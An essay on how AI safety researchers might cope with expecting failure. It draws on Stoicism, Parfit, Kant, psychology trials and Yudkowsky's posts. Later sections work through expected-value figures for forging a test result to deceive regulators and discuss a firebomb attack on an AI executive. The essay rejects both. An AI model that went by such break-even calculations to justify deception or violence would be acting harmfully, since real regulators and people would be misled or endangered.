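A person can also escape failure by wanting less. Berlin, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, calls this "the retreat to the inner citadel". A tyrant can threaten a man's property, freedom and family, but has no hold over him if he has stopped caring about them. Berlin adds that a person can end the pain of a wounded leg by healing the wound, or by cutting off the leg and learning to want nothing that requires it.

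Berlin attributes this strategy to ascetics, Buddhist sages and the Stoics, and he thinks it appeals to people when the outside world is especially cruel or unjust. He connects it with Greece after the Macedonian conquest, Rome after the Republic and Germany after the Thirty Years War. He says it can bring serenity and strength, but calls it an unmistakable form of "the doctrine of sour grapes". He argues that a man who locks himself indoors may be freer than if his enemy had caught him, but not freer than if he had beaten his enemy.

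Berlin was writing about political freedom, and his description fits some Stoics badly. He says the retreating man removes the obstacles from his path by abandoning the path. But Helvidius kept going to the senate, and the archer keeps shooting. They give up the belief that the result is good, so Berlin's charge applies more to what they value than to what they do. It applies fully to someone who has stopped working on AI risk because she thinks only her peace of mind is up to her.

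Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) studies how people's wishes adapt to what they can get. Its title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fox is mistaken, since the grapes are not sour. The fox could have avoided the mistake by ceasing to want them, but he would have been better off with the grapes. That would not be so if satisfying one's desires were all that mattered, because changing a desire to suit the world would then be just as good as changing the world.

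Holton contrasts the fox in the sour grapes fable with Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately try to shape their desires to fit the world. He thinks this "character planning" can be perfectly rational, whereas the fox's desires change without his awareness. By this standard, a researcher who knowingly adopts dignity or virtue as her reason to work is unlike the fox. She would resemble him if, after a year of bad news, she noticed that she no longer cared much about humanity's survival and had started telling people that the striving was always the point.

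Elster says he had once been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters, and he later saw "hubris" in the belief that one can master one's soul. Some states can't be reached by aiming at them. Trying to sleep keeps an insomniac awake, and the novelist Stendhal could not become natural by trying. The comfort of having lived well may be another such state. If it comes from working for others' survival because one cares about it, a researcher who does the work for the comfort may not get it.

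The original aim can also be lost when people know what they are doing. Parfit considers whether consequentialists might do most good by making themselves believe some other moral theory and forgetting why they did so. He calls a theory that recommends this "self-effacing". He doubts that it would be wise for everybody to do this, because the new belief might one day make a disaster such as nuclear war more likely, and nobody would remember that it was only supposed to be useful. He suggests that a few people should go on believing the original theory and keep the evidence.

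### Three questions to ask of a framing

These arguments suggest a test of whether a framing serves the consequentialist aim or replaces it. Does the framing lead someone to the same acts that concern for survival would? Would she drop it if she learned that it was lowering humanity's chances? Does she still see failure as a loss?

Clare's case is a reason not to require that a framing and the consequentialist aim always recommend the same acts. A framing that leads a researcher to make one poor choice a year may be worth having if she would do nothing without it. But if it regularly leads her to choose the worse project, it has replaced the consequentialist aim, whatever she says about her motives.

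A researcher meets Railton's counterfactual condition if she would drop the framing when it stopped serving the consequentialist aim. Parfit's image of a cut cord describes what happens when nobody meets that condition. Her saying that she would drop the framing is weak evidence that she would. She would have better evidence if she had told a colleague in advance which results would make her change course, and the colleague was free to remind her later.

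A researcher who has learned to be calm can still judge that extinction would be terrible, and the question about loss is about that judgement. If she no longer thinks so, her desires have adapted like those of the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, and she has less reason to look for mistakes in her work. A consequentialist could in principle approve even of that if it somehow made the researcher more effective, but would then be relying on someone who no longer cares about the result to keep producing it.

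The ancient Stoic framing does not treat extinction as a real loss, since Epictetus and Chrysippus would not count it as an evil. Becker's modern version, the accounts of virtue in Aristotle and Adams, and Kant's account of duty all leave room for the thought that something dreadful has happened. Yudkowsky insists that extinction would be dreadful. The framings differ more when the researcher has to choose what to do.

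### Giving up a cherished project

The researcher has spent six years on her methods for detecting hidden reasoning. They work, but she gives them only a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference to whether humanity survives. A colleague describes a dull project to secure the computers that run the most advanced models, and after a month of checking, she concludes that she could do three times as much good there. Concern for survival clearly favours the move, which would save an expected 160,000 more lives.

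A Stoic who follows Antipater should leave a weaker project for a stronger one, because staying is not doing everything in her power. But if she followed the popular advice to focus on what she controls, she would stay, since she has far more control over work in a field she knows. She would also stay if she thought of herself as loyal and persevering, unless she remembered that her loyalty is to the people in danger and not to the method. With practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, she would remember this.

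Duty may give no answer, because Kant leaves latitude in how we help others and both projects are serious ways of helping. If she has promised her team another year, duty may even count against the move, and a consequentialist would also give some weight to a promise that others have planned around. Dignity points give the clearest answer, because the dull project earns three times as many.

### Handing the work to someone better

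Now suppose she stays, and a younger researcher joins the team. He would lead it much better than she does, raising the project's chance of success from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. She would raise money and book meeting rooms instead.

Stoicism handles this case surprisingly well. Stoics count her position as an external, and she can be as just and patient booking rooms as running experiments, so by stepping aside she loses nothing they call good. Duty also favours stepping aside, once she has handed over her work properly, just as it favoured calling the locksmith to the vault.

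Virtue-based reasons are more likely to replace the consequentialist aim, because a person who wants to be brave may want a front-line role for herself. Parfit compares two people who relieve suffering, one out of sympathy and the belief that suffering is bad, and the other because he wants to think of himself as morally good. Parfit finds the first person better, although only the second treats acting morally as an aim in its own right. A researcher like the first will be pleased to learn that someone else can do more.

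Parfit adds a case in which a dying man intends to murder Y as his last act, while a forest fire threatens Z. You can try to talk the man out of it or try to rescue Z, and you have a slightly better chance of rescuing Z. Many people would try to rescue Z, even though dissuading the man would prevent a wrong as well as a death. They seem to give no separate weight to the wrong. By the same reasoning, the researcher shouldn't keep the job just because it would be finer for her to have done it.

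Under the dignity framing, the answer depends on whose points she counts. Stepping aside raises humanity's odds, so it earns humanity more points. But Yudkowsky also spoke of individuals dying with points of their own, and someone keeping a personal tally might credit the new leader with everything the team achieves. She can correct this by counting the difference her decision makes, even when she decides to leave the work to somebody else.

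### Taking a gamble

The researcher's prospects have worsened, and she now puts humanity's survival at 1%. Diplomats ask her whether to force an early vote on a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development. She thinks the vote has a 10% chance of passing, which would raise the chance of survival to 20%. If it fails, the talks will collapse, and the chance will fall to 0.1%. Her expected chance of survival if they hold the vote is

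0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2.09%.

This is more than double the current 1%, and the difference is about 87 million lives in expectation. Everyone in danger has a better chance of living if the vote goes ahead.

Several framings would still lead her to advise against it. The Stoics sometimes argued from what it is reasonable to expect, and it is reasonable to expect the vote to fail. Someone who sees duty mainly as avoiding complicity in harm will notice that nine times out of ten she will have helped to make things worse. Courage doesn't settle the question, because whether the vote would be brave or rash depends on whether the risk is worth taking, which she can only find out by weighing the possible outcomes by their likelihood.

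Dignity points can also lead her astray. The table shows the log odds in base 2, which are −6.6 at the present 1%.

| Result of the vote | Probability | Chance of survival | Log odds | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | −2.0 | +4.6 |
| Fails | 90% | 0.1% | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Average | | 2.09% | −9.2 | −2.5 |

If she averages the points across the possible results, the vote lowers humanity's score by about 2.5 bits, so she would advise against it even though it doubles everyone's chance of survival. On these figures, someone who maximised the chance of survival would favour the vote if its chance of passing were above about 4.5%, while someone who maximised average log odds would wait until it was above about 42%.

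The reason is the shape of the logarithm. Below 50%, a fall from 1% to 0.1% subtracts 3.3 bits though survival drops by less than one percentage point, while the gain of 19 percentage points if the vote passes adds only 4.6 bits. Above 50%, gains get the extra weight. Suppose survival stood at 99%, and a plan had a 90% chance of raising it to 99.9% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 80%. Expected survival would fall to 97.91%, a loss of 87 million lives, but average log odds would rise by the same 2.5 bits, so averaging the points is not a form of caution.

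The conflict disappears if she scores the plan before anyone votes. If the vote takes place, humanity's overall chance of survival is 2.09%. That is about −5.5 in log odds, so agreeing to the vote adds roughly 1.1 bits. Log odds always rise with probability, so anyone who scores options this way will rank them exactly as someone who cares only about the chance of survival would.

Besides giving the right answer, this method has the advantage of not penalizing people for learning the news. Suppose the ballots are already in a sealed box. Opening it doesn't affect who lives or dies, but it replaces a 2.09% chance with either 20% or 0.1%, and the average log odds drop by 3.6 bits. Someone who scored points after the news came in would therefore have a reason to leave the box shut. If she waited until humanity's fate was certain, the chance would be 0% or 100%, so the log odds would be negative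 or positive infinity and would have no average.

But people tend to look at their score afterwards. If the vote fails, as it probably will, the researcher will remember a decision that lost her 3.3 bits and may be timid the next time. To use the points well, she has to give herself credit for a good gamble even when she loses, as a sensible poker player does.

Her figures could also be wrong, which is a better reason to hesitate than the lost points. If the true chance of passing is 3%, the vote lowers humanity's chance of survival. Connor Leahy, in a discussion that a reader quoted under the 60-second summary, took Yudkowsky's post to include a warning against rash plans that look bad to many people, since nobody "can do the full utilitarian calculus". A treaty vote is not that sort of plan, but the researcher should ask the diplomats how they arrived at 10% before she tells them to go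 ahead.

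## What the evidence shows about coping, effort and judgement

Psychologists can partly test whether a framing keeps someone working and whether she works on the right things. They can measure how distressed people are, how much work they do, or how well they choose what to do. A framing might improve one of these and harm another.

For the researcher, choosing the right work matters most. She thinks she could do three times as much good in computer security as in her own project. Increasing her hours on that project from 40 to 60 a week would do at most one and a half times as much. A framing that made her happier and more diligent, but too attached to her project to leave it, would therefore do more harm than good. Unfortunately, most of the studies measure distress rather than how well people choose their work.

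### Trials of Stoic training

Controlled trials of Stoic training are rare. The psychologist MacLellan, writing in *Investigating the Impact of Stoicism For Those At Risk of Anxiety*, knew of no earlier trial than the one he had just published with Derakshan in 2021. They randomly assigned 45 people who worried a lot to three groups. One group did Stoic exercises. Another did the exercises and a hard memory task, in which people follow a stream of sounds and a stream of images and say when either matches the one from several steps earlier. The control group did an easy version of the memory task.

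The Stoic exercises came with daily readings, mostly from ancient authors. Participants traced unhelpful judgements to their origins, predicted the day's difficulties and planned for them, and listed what they had done well, done badly or left undone. After eight sessions, rumination (dwelling on sad or hopeless thoughts) had fallen by 18% in one of the groups with Stoic training and by 13% in the other, compared with the control group. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out her plans, rose by 15% after Stoic training. The trial found no significant effect on anxiety or on attentional control, the ability to ignore distractions and stay on task.

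The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. A fall from 4 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a 25% drop, but on a scale of 0 to 4 the same change would be a fall from 3 to 2, or 33%. The failure to find some effects is also only weak evidence that they don't exist. With about 15 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary) only about a quarter of the time.

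A researcher who lies awake worrying about the end of the world might well benefit from ruminating less. High worriers often overestimate dangers, but an exercise that helps them let go of gloomy judgements could do harm if the judgement is accurate. Her 5% estimate is certainly bad for her mood, but it may still be accurate. The trial didn't measure whether participants' forecasts became better or worse.

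In *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy*, Boostani, Momeni and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 dialysis patients in Birjand, Iran, to eight weeks of Stoic teaching or to a control group that received the lessons only after the study. Each week, patients in the teaching group listened to a 20-minute podcast, then discussed it one-on-one with a researcher. Two patients dropped out of each group.

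A month after the course, average distress in the Stoic group had fallen from 15.2 to 10.2 on a scale of 0 to 40, while in the control group it had risen from 13.7 to 15.2. After adjustment for some differences between the groups, the estimated benefit was 4.75 points, though the data are consistent with anything from 0.6 to 8.9. The paper reports the effect on distress as 0.35 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads give about 0.6. The Stoic group also became more confident about managing their illness, by an adjusted 8.8 points on six questions each scored up to 10, a large effect of about 1.1 standard deviations.

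Some of this benefit may not have come from Stoicism. Patients in the control group had no weekly conversation with anyone, and company alone can cheer people up. The Stoic group was also nearly nine years younger on average, and the main analysis didn't adjust for age.

Boostani and colleagues cite evidence that more confident dialysis patients take better care of themselves and follow their treatment more closely. Confidence might likewise help a safety researcher keep working, but it might also make her slower to see that her methods don't work.

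Medical students are a closer match, since they are learning to help people whom they will sometimes fail to save. Brown, MacLellan and colleagues (2022), in *Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?*, gave 24 third-year students 12 days of similar exercises. In one, students imagined a situation in which a patient needed empathy, considered what might go wrong and prepared for it. The students rated themselves more resilient and more empathetic afterwards, which is some evidence against the fear that Stoic practice makes people cold. In interviews, they said that imagining setbacks had helped them prepare emotionally and practically. However, the study had no control group, and it began in May 2020, when the pandemic had interrupted the students' hospital placements, so few of them could have practised empathy with patients.

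Many more people have taken part in Stoic Week, a seven-day online programme. A case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, reports that it had over 25,000 participants between 2017 and 2020, and that negative emotions fell by 14% on average and satisfaction with life rose by 13%. Stoicism Today's *Stoic Week 2025 Report* covers the thirteenth year of the programme's research, which still relies on questionnaires at the start and end of the week. Robertson (2020), in *Research on Stoic Mindfulness and Resilience Training (SMRT)*, reports that on a four-week course taken by just over 500 people in 2014, negative emotions fell by 23% and satisfaction with life rose by 27%. He calls the findings promising but says they need confirmation by more rigorous methods.

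Some participants probably signed up because they were having a bad month, and they might have felt better by the end anyway. Anyone who found the exercises useless could leave without filling in the second questionnaire. Even a sample of 25,000 doesn't correct for either problem.

It is also unclear whether Stoicism adds anything to ordinary therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment in which people examine and revise distressing thoughts, already draws on Stoic ideas. The psychotherapist Tim LeBon, who had advised on the 2021 trial, asked MacLellan whether Stoicism could yet offer anything that such therapists don't. MacLellan replied that it was too early to say so. For now, a distressed researcher has at least as much reason to see a therapist as to study Stoicism.

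### Hiding a feeling and examining it

Some studies that seem to show that being stoic makes people unhappy measure something different from the ancient practice. Psychologists use the term "Stoic ideology" for the everyday belief that people should endure pain quietly and neither feel nor show strong emotion. In one survey, 1,307 university students in the United States, New Zealand and Norway rated how far they agreed with statements of this kind, such as that they would prefer to be unemotional. In all three countries, students who agreed more strongly tended to be less happy and to find less meaning in their lives.

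The researchers expected the ideology to be linked to less pleasure and, more weakly, to less meaning, but they found this pattern only in New Zealand. The association with lower wellbeing came mainly from two beliefs, that people shouldn't talk about their feelings and that they shouldn't have strong ones. Students who accepted death, which the questionnaire also counts as part of the ideology, were if anything more interested in living meaningfully. Because the survey questioned everyone only once, we can't tell from it whether keeping quiet about feelings causes unhappiness or results from it.

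Suppose the researcher sees a test result that frightens her. If she suppresses the fear, she keeps a straight face in the meeting and tells nobody. If she follows Epictetus, she puts into words the judgement behind the fear, perhaps that the company's monitoring has failed, and asks whether it is true. If it's false, she can stop worrying, and if it's true, her colleagues need to hear it. Suppression could therefore deprive a safety team of early warnings, which would damage its judgement as well as its members' wellbeing.

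*The pitfalls of “toughing it out”* (2025), a review of research on cancer patients, distinguishes Stoicism, the philosophy, from lower-case stoicism, which often involves suppressing emotion. The review links this suppression to more stress and lower wellbeing. *Dismantling Stoic Myths* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference that October, likewise links the attitudes of modern Stoics to psychological strengths rather than to suppression. This too is a correlation, and resilient people may be more attracted to Stoicism in the first place.

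### Do people with sacred values ignore numbers?

A sense of duty might lead people to make worse choices when numbers matter, because someone who feels bound to protect human life might refuse to weigh one group of lives against another. Psychologists have studied this through "protected values", which are things a person refuses to trade away however great the benefit. A protected value isn't quite a Kantian duty, since a person can have a duty to rescue people and still care how many she rescues, but the two often go together. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with protected values paid less attention to quantities.

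Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (2007), found that how much such people attend to consequences depends on how one asks. They gave 74 American undergraduates three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. In another, students could divert a food convoy to a larger refugee camp, which would save 1,000 people but leave 100 in the first camp to die. In the third, they could give a logging company a small forest to protect a larger one.

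Half of the students received a version of the dam problem in which opening the dam would kill two species. They said whether they would open it, then named the largest loss they would accept. A student who would accept losing five species to save 20 scored 5/20, or 0.25. The other half answered yes or no to a list of possible losses, from two species to 18, and their score was the largest share they accepted. In both halves, a higher score counted as greater sensitivity to quantity. Students who afterwards said that causing such losses could never be acceptable, whatever the benefits, counted as having a protected value.

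When students had to name a limit, those with more protected values tended to have lower scores. The correlation was −0.57, where −1 and 1 are perfect relationships and 0 is none. When students worked through the list instead, the correlation was +0.38, so those with more protected values tended to accept larger losses to prevent a still greater one. Values unrelated to the dilemmas, such as opposition to jailing peaceful dissidents, predicted the scores only weakly. This suggests that the students didn't simply divide into people who follow rules and people who weigh consequences.

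Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. In their account, asking for a limit makes people think about whether they may cause harm at all, while a list makes them compare what each option would save and destroy. They give the example of someone who would never want to sell a family heirloom but who, if she did decide to sell, might insist on the best price out of the same respect for it. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues later developed this explanation in *Attending to Moral Values* and further examined how the wording of questions and answers affects such trade-offs.

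The experimenters report a weakness in the result in a footnote, crediting the psychologist Jonathan Baron. A student who says yes to every loss on the list gets the highest score, even if she ignored the numbers and just preferred to act. The sample was also small, with 37 students answering each version, so the correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.63. The students had nothing at stake, and the dilemmas gave them exact outcomes, whereas a safety researcher works with uncertain probabilities and colleagues who disagree about them.

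Even so, the experiment suggests an easy precaution for the treaty vote. The researcher could ask herself whether she would support the vote if it had a 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% chance of passing. If she instead asks whether she could ever support a vote that might wreck the talks, she may think only about the harm she could cause. On the figures given earlier, her answer should change from no to yes between 2% and 5%. If it never changes, either her figures or her sense of duty needs rechecking.

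### People who expect doom and are calm

No experiment has tested these framings on people who expect AI to destroy the world, so the most direct evidence is what such people say about themselves. Ozy Brennan's *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* (2026) introduces an article for *Asterisk* magazine about people who expect superintelligence soon and are relaxed about it. One is Matthew Gray, a board member of a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community. Gray counts ageing, multiple sclerosis and AI as terminal conditions, and isn't very worried about the multiple sclerosis because he thinks AI will probably kill him first.

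Ozy objected that it would be upsetting to expect another 47 years, based on an actuarial table, and then discover there were only five. The interviewees thought this naive, since a car accident or cancer could have cut those years short at any time. In their view, AI makes an existing problem much worse.

This may help with the fear of one's own death, but extinction, unlike most deaths, leaves no one behind. One of Ozy's readers had taken comfort in the thought that people would remember their work after their death, and found that extinction made the work seem a bit pointless. Another reader found it odd that people say they have no control over the outcome and then spend all their working hours trying to prevent it. Epictetus could answer the second reader with his division between what is up to us and what is not. He has less to offer the first reader, whom he would have told not to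 count on being remembered.

Velcro City's *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* is a much harsher response. The critic takes the term "cosy catastrophe" from the science fiction writer Brian Aldiss, who used it for stories whose heroes have a good time while everyone else dies. The critic then quotes interviewees who seem to fit that description. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, recommends drinking the good whiskey. Ben Woden, who manages operations for a research fellowship, would "really, really prefer to die fighting", by which he means staying in his job. The critic concludes that these people are performing a fear they don't feel, because truly frightened people do uncomfortable things, such as turning up at town meetings to stop a data centre.

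The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people with terminal illnesses also drink good whiskey and nobody concludes that they doubt the diagnosis. One interviewee, Duleba, had always been careful with money and now spends it more freely, which would be expensive if the belief were a pretence. A reader of Ozy's suggested that people who are unsure when or whether the end will come have reason to avoid drastic changes, and Barak similarly advised young people to plan for the futures in which they survive. But the critic is right that staying calm is easier for people with comfortable jobs, and their comfort is not evidence either way about whether those jobs do any good.

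A more serious problem is that the article is about people who are calm, so it can't show how many others tried the same ways of thinking and found no relief. People who have quit the field are also harder to find and less likely to be asked. Suppose that 200 people adopt one of these ways of thinking, and that a year later 120 have left the field and 60 of the remaining 80 are calm. A journalist who interviews only those who remain will find that 75% are calm, although only 30% of the original group are both calm and still working. The people who left might be miserable, or they might be doing more good elsewhere, but the journalist can't tell without interviewing them.

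### Accounts of what helped and what hurt

Yudkowsky's essay about staying sane by refusing drama describes one person's experience, though at least one reader, Raymond Arnold, also found it useful. Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write it, had been "veering towards a certain kind of melodrama" about the danger, and it helped him to hear that he could choose not to.

The essay also describes how Yudkowsky responded to his own mistake of trying, as a teenager, to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He says he later reviewed what he had got wrong and changed how he worked, without making his regret the centre of the story. This is a sensible distinction, since a researcher can learn from an error without suffering over it for years. But his distaste for drama could affect his choices. He scorns journalists who ask how he is coping, though he says some of them have become worried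 themselves. A commenter pointed out that brushing off such a journalist might waste a chance to influence public debate.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by Ruby, takes nearly the opposite approach to painful feelings. It draws on therapies that teach people to accept their emotions without accepting the situation that causes them. Fear and grief can stay in the background during a meal or a drive, and they often fade sooner if people don't fight them. Ruby has noticed that desperation to escape a feeling can prompt action but makes the action less effective.

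Ruby says depression seems to make every prediction gloomier, and that uncertainty is so unpleasant that people can be tempted to settle on certain doom. If this is common, some of the field's very low estimates of the chance of success may partly reflect the forecasters' moods. A researcher could check for this by writing down her forecasts on good days and bad days and comparing them.

Ruby suggests working the longest hours when the outcome could go either way, and keeping more time for ordinary life when success is very unlikely. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the researcher's work would save about five times as many lives in expectation at Christiano's 50% as at 5%. The work would still save a great many lives at 5%, so the advice supports taking weekends off but not quitting.

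The clearest report of harm is in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish was fairly sure that Yudkowsky's criticism had damaged the leading researcher's motivation, but unsure by how much. He knew of it from one conversation, and he did not indicate whether the researcher worked fewer hours or abandoned a good project. Some of the plans may also have deserved to be abandoned.

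Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, somewhat confident that his alternative, playing to one's outs, helped him and people like him, and not very confident that it would help people in general. One commenter worried that readers liked the new phrase because it was less depressing rather than because it directed them to anything useful. Popularity is a poor test of a framing because people may like it only for making them feel better.

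### Studying distress, effort and choices together

The table shows what the main sources measured or described. None of them covers all three outcomes.

| Source | Distress or wellbeing | Amount of work | Quality of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan | Rumination, anxiety, self-efficacy | No | No |
| Boostani and colleagues | Distress, confidence in managing illness | No | No |
| Brown and colleagues | Self-rated resilience and empathy | No | No |
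| Stoic Week and the Robertson course | Emotions, satisfaction with life | No | No |
| Three-country student survey | Happiness, meaning in life | No | No |
| Bartels and Medin | No | No | Imaginary trade-offs only |
| Ozy's interviews | Calm, in people's own words | Still working, but no hours given | No |
| Ladish's conversation | No | Lower motivation, but no hours given | No |

Philosophy Feel Good's *What the Workplace Stoicism Research Gets Right* describes a trial from April 2025 that comes closer to the middle of the table. Workers practised cognitive reappraisal, reinterpreting a situation to change how they felt about it, and their job performance was still better a month later. The blog calls reappraisal the core of Stoic thinking. But doing a job well is different from choosing the right job. The researcher could earn excellent reviews for her detection methods while the computer-security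 project went undone.

A better study would randomly assign safety researchers to one of three framings (dignity, playing to one's outs or Stoic exercises) or to a control group that continued as before. It would measure their self-reported distress and the hours they worked. It would also use hypothetical decisions with known probabilities, like the treaty vote, to test whether they chose the option that saved the most lives in expectation. The study would need about 64 people in each group, or 256 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. Recruiting that many would be hard in such a small field, and the study would also have to follow up with everyone who resigned.

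## Ethical limits and resignations when failure looks likely

People who expect a catastrophe face the choice of whether to lie, steal or hurt someone in the hope of preventing it, and whether to keep working for a company that may cause it. None of the studies of coping covers either choice. People can reach different answers to both depending on whether they reason from results, duty or character.

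### "The price point of failure"

In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky imagined a reader who wants to gain resources by lying to everyone about how much hope there is. He replied that this might be debatable if the lie would really save the world, but that it won't, so the liar would give up her ethics for nothing. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote, and he concluded that he was a relatively safe person to be near while the world was ending.

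The argument depends on two claims: that only saving the world could excuse a serious wrong, and that no wrong anyone could commit would realistically save it. Yudkowsky defends the second. He thinks untested plans in a field this difficult do far worse than they look, so one that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has almost none. He also thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. Finally, he argues that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, so they can't coordinate when a real opportunity comes.

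His example is robbing a bank to help the poor. Someone who is good at thinking about consequences will immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the insurance costs and what happens to a society where people do this. He advises anyone who sees only the money reaching the poor to stop calculating and rely on ordinary feelings about right and wrong.

However, a plan that will probably fail can still have high expected value, as the researcher's career does. A lie with the same one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone would also save 80,000 lives in expectation, if it did no harm. Yudkowsky therefore can't reject the lie just because it would probably fail. To reject it, he has to rely on his claims about the damage that lies and desperate schemes do.

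### If the lie might work

Suppose the researcher could forge a test result to show that a company's new model had tried to escape. If regulators believe her and halt the project, humanity's chance of survival will rise from 5% to 25%. If they find her out, people will stop believing genuine warnings, and the chance will fall to 4%. With a 2% chance of fooling the regulators, the expected chance of survival is

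0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.42%.

This is below 5%, so the forgery would do more harm than good. But if she has a 10% chance of fooling them, the result is 6.1%, an expected gain of 88 million lives. The forgery breaks even when her chance of fooling them is just under 5%.

Yudkowsky would doubt the 10%, probably rightly, but he would be objecting only to her estimate. A person who thinks she has a duty not to deceive regulators would refuse to do so whether the figure was 2%, 10% or 60%. Aristotle reaches a similar position by reasoning about character. He says the names of theft and murder already imply that they are bad, so there is no right time or way to commit them.

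Many people who believe in duties are less strict, and think the duty not to lie gives way when enough lives are at stake. They then have to ask how likely the lie is to save those lives, so the odds matter again. The researcher could avoid that question only by holding that she shouldn't forge the report even if forging it were certain to save everyone, which few people could believe.

Yudkowsky's principle also restrains people less as they become more hopeful. He is safe to be near because he thinks no terrible act would work. An optimist with the same principle and a promising scheme might be dangerous. He warned that he was not promising to "play nice", and when his imagined reader worried about some of his self-proclaimed fans, he admitted that he had failed to teach them what he knew. If 1,000 people resolve to break the rules only when it would save the world, and each has a 1% chance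 of mistaking a bad scheme for one that would, about ten of them will carry one out. A consequentialist therefore has reason to want people to follow firm rules, much as Parfit wanted them to be strongly disposed not to kill.

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wants a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a few internationally supervised data centres. If diplomacy failed, governments would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this force, which people can predict and avoid, from violence that might come from anyone at any time.

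His argument against unlawful violence is again that it would not work. A ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people on the other side of the planet. If the head of an AI company tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him. If the company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, but stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. Attacks also lose the movement public sympathy.

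Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. The comparison corrects a real confusion, because being sure of doom is no evidence that a particular crime would help. But his argument still depends on the chance that the crime would help. One commenter pointed out that the attacker presumably thought Altman was helping to cause the race to build AI, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer.

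Readers also disputed the history. One had reviewed the research on protest and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that violent groups that win tend to hide or justify what they did, so the statistics undercount them. The first reader's 80% is weaker than Yudkowsky's flat "It would not work", but it is still plenty of reason to avoid violence for anyone who also considers the people it injures.

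### Is there a principle against it?

Another commenter asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act, given how much technology companies can spend on politics, and whether any fundamental moral principle makes non-state violence always wrong. Someone replied that defeating the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning in the legislature. That is surely true, but it again addresses whether violence would work rather than whether it is always wrong.

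In *On the Common Saying*, the essay in which he replies to Mendelssohn, Kant holds that subjects may never use force against their ruler, even a tyrannical one. He would therefore have had to condemn the plot against Hitler for which Bonhoeffer died. A ban on all force would be too strong in everyday cases too, since nearly everyone thinks a person may fight off an attacker.

Another commenter argued against Yudkowsky on grounds of self-defence, saying that we should neither expect nor hope that reasonable people will do nothing about those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The commenter cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I as legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking. But people usually accept force as self-defence only when it could stop the attack and nothing milder would, and throwing a firebomb at an executive's house meets neither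 condition.

A more modest principle is that private people may not attack others over a danger that lawful politics can still address. It forbids the firebomb without requiring an estimate of its effect on AI progress, and it allows Bonhoeffer's resistance because he could not oppose the Nazis through elections. It would be hard to argue that lawful politics has already failed on AI, since Yudkowsky himself thinks a remark of his may have led politicians to add limits on chip exports to a proposed ban on new data centres.

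### Can a sense of duty make people dangerous?

It might seem dangerous to give a desperate person an absolute duty. Someone who believes he must do whatever it takes to save humanity, however poor the odds, may think the law against arson trivial. If he also accepts Harry's "heroic responsibility", he will think he is at fault for everything he hasn't yet tried.

A duty to achieve a result is dangerous when it outranks every other duty. It then resembles a consequentialist calculation that leaves out side effects. Kant's duty to help others is different, because it never permits murder as a means. Someone who feels a duty to try to save humanity is therefore safe for others only if she feels an even stronger duty not to do certain things in the attempt.

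Ideas about character could also be used to justify violence. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the attacker might have meant to show how deeply he believed in his cause. Telling such a person that violence won't work may not persuade him, because he isn't aiming at a result. Adams's warning about symbolic acts that damage what they stand for is a better reply, because setting fire to someone's home endangers human life, which the attacker wanted to defend. Yudkowsky adds that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 spent years working on agreements to limit the spread of the bomb, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

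### George and the weapons laboratory

Most people who fear AI will never consider violence, but thousands of them work for the companies that build it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar situation in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who will do the research faster.

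Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that Williams was attacking, seems to require George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he also objected to how utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what the other man would do as for his own actions. They also treat his opposition to the weapons as one more preference to weigh, although he has built his life around such convictions. If he has to set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans tip the calculation against it, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

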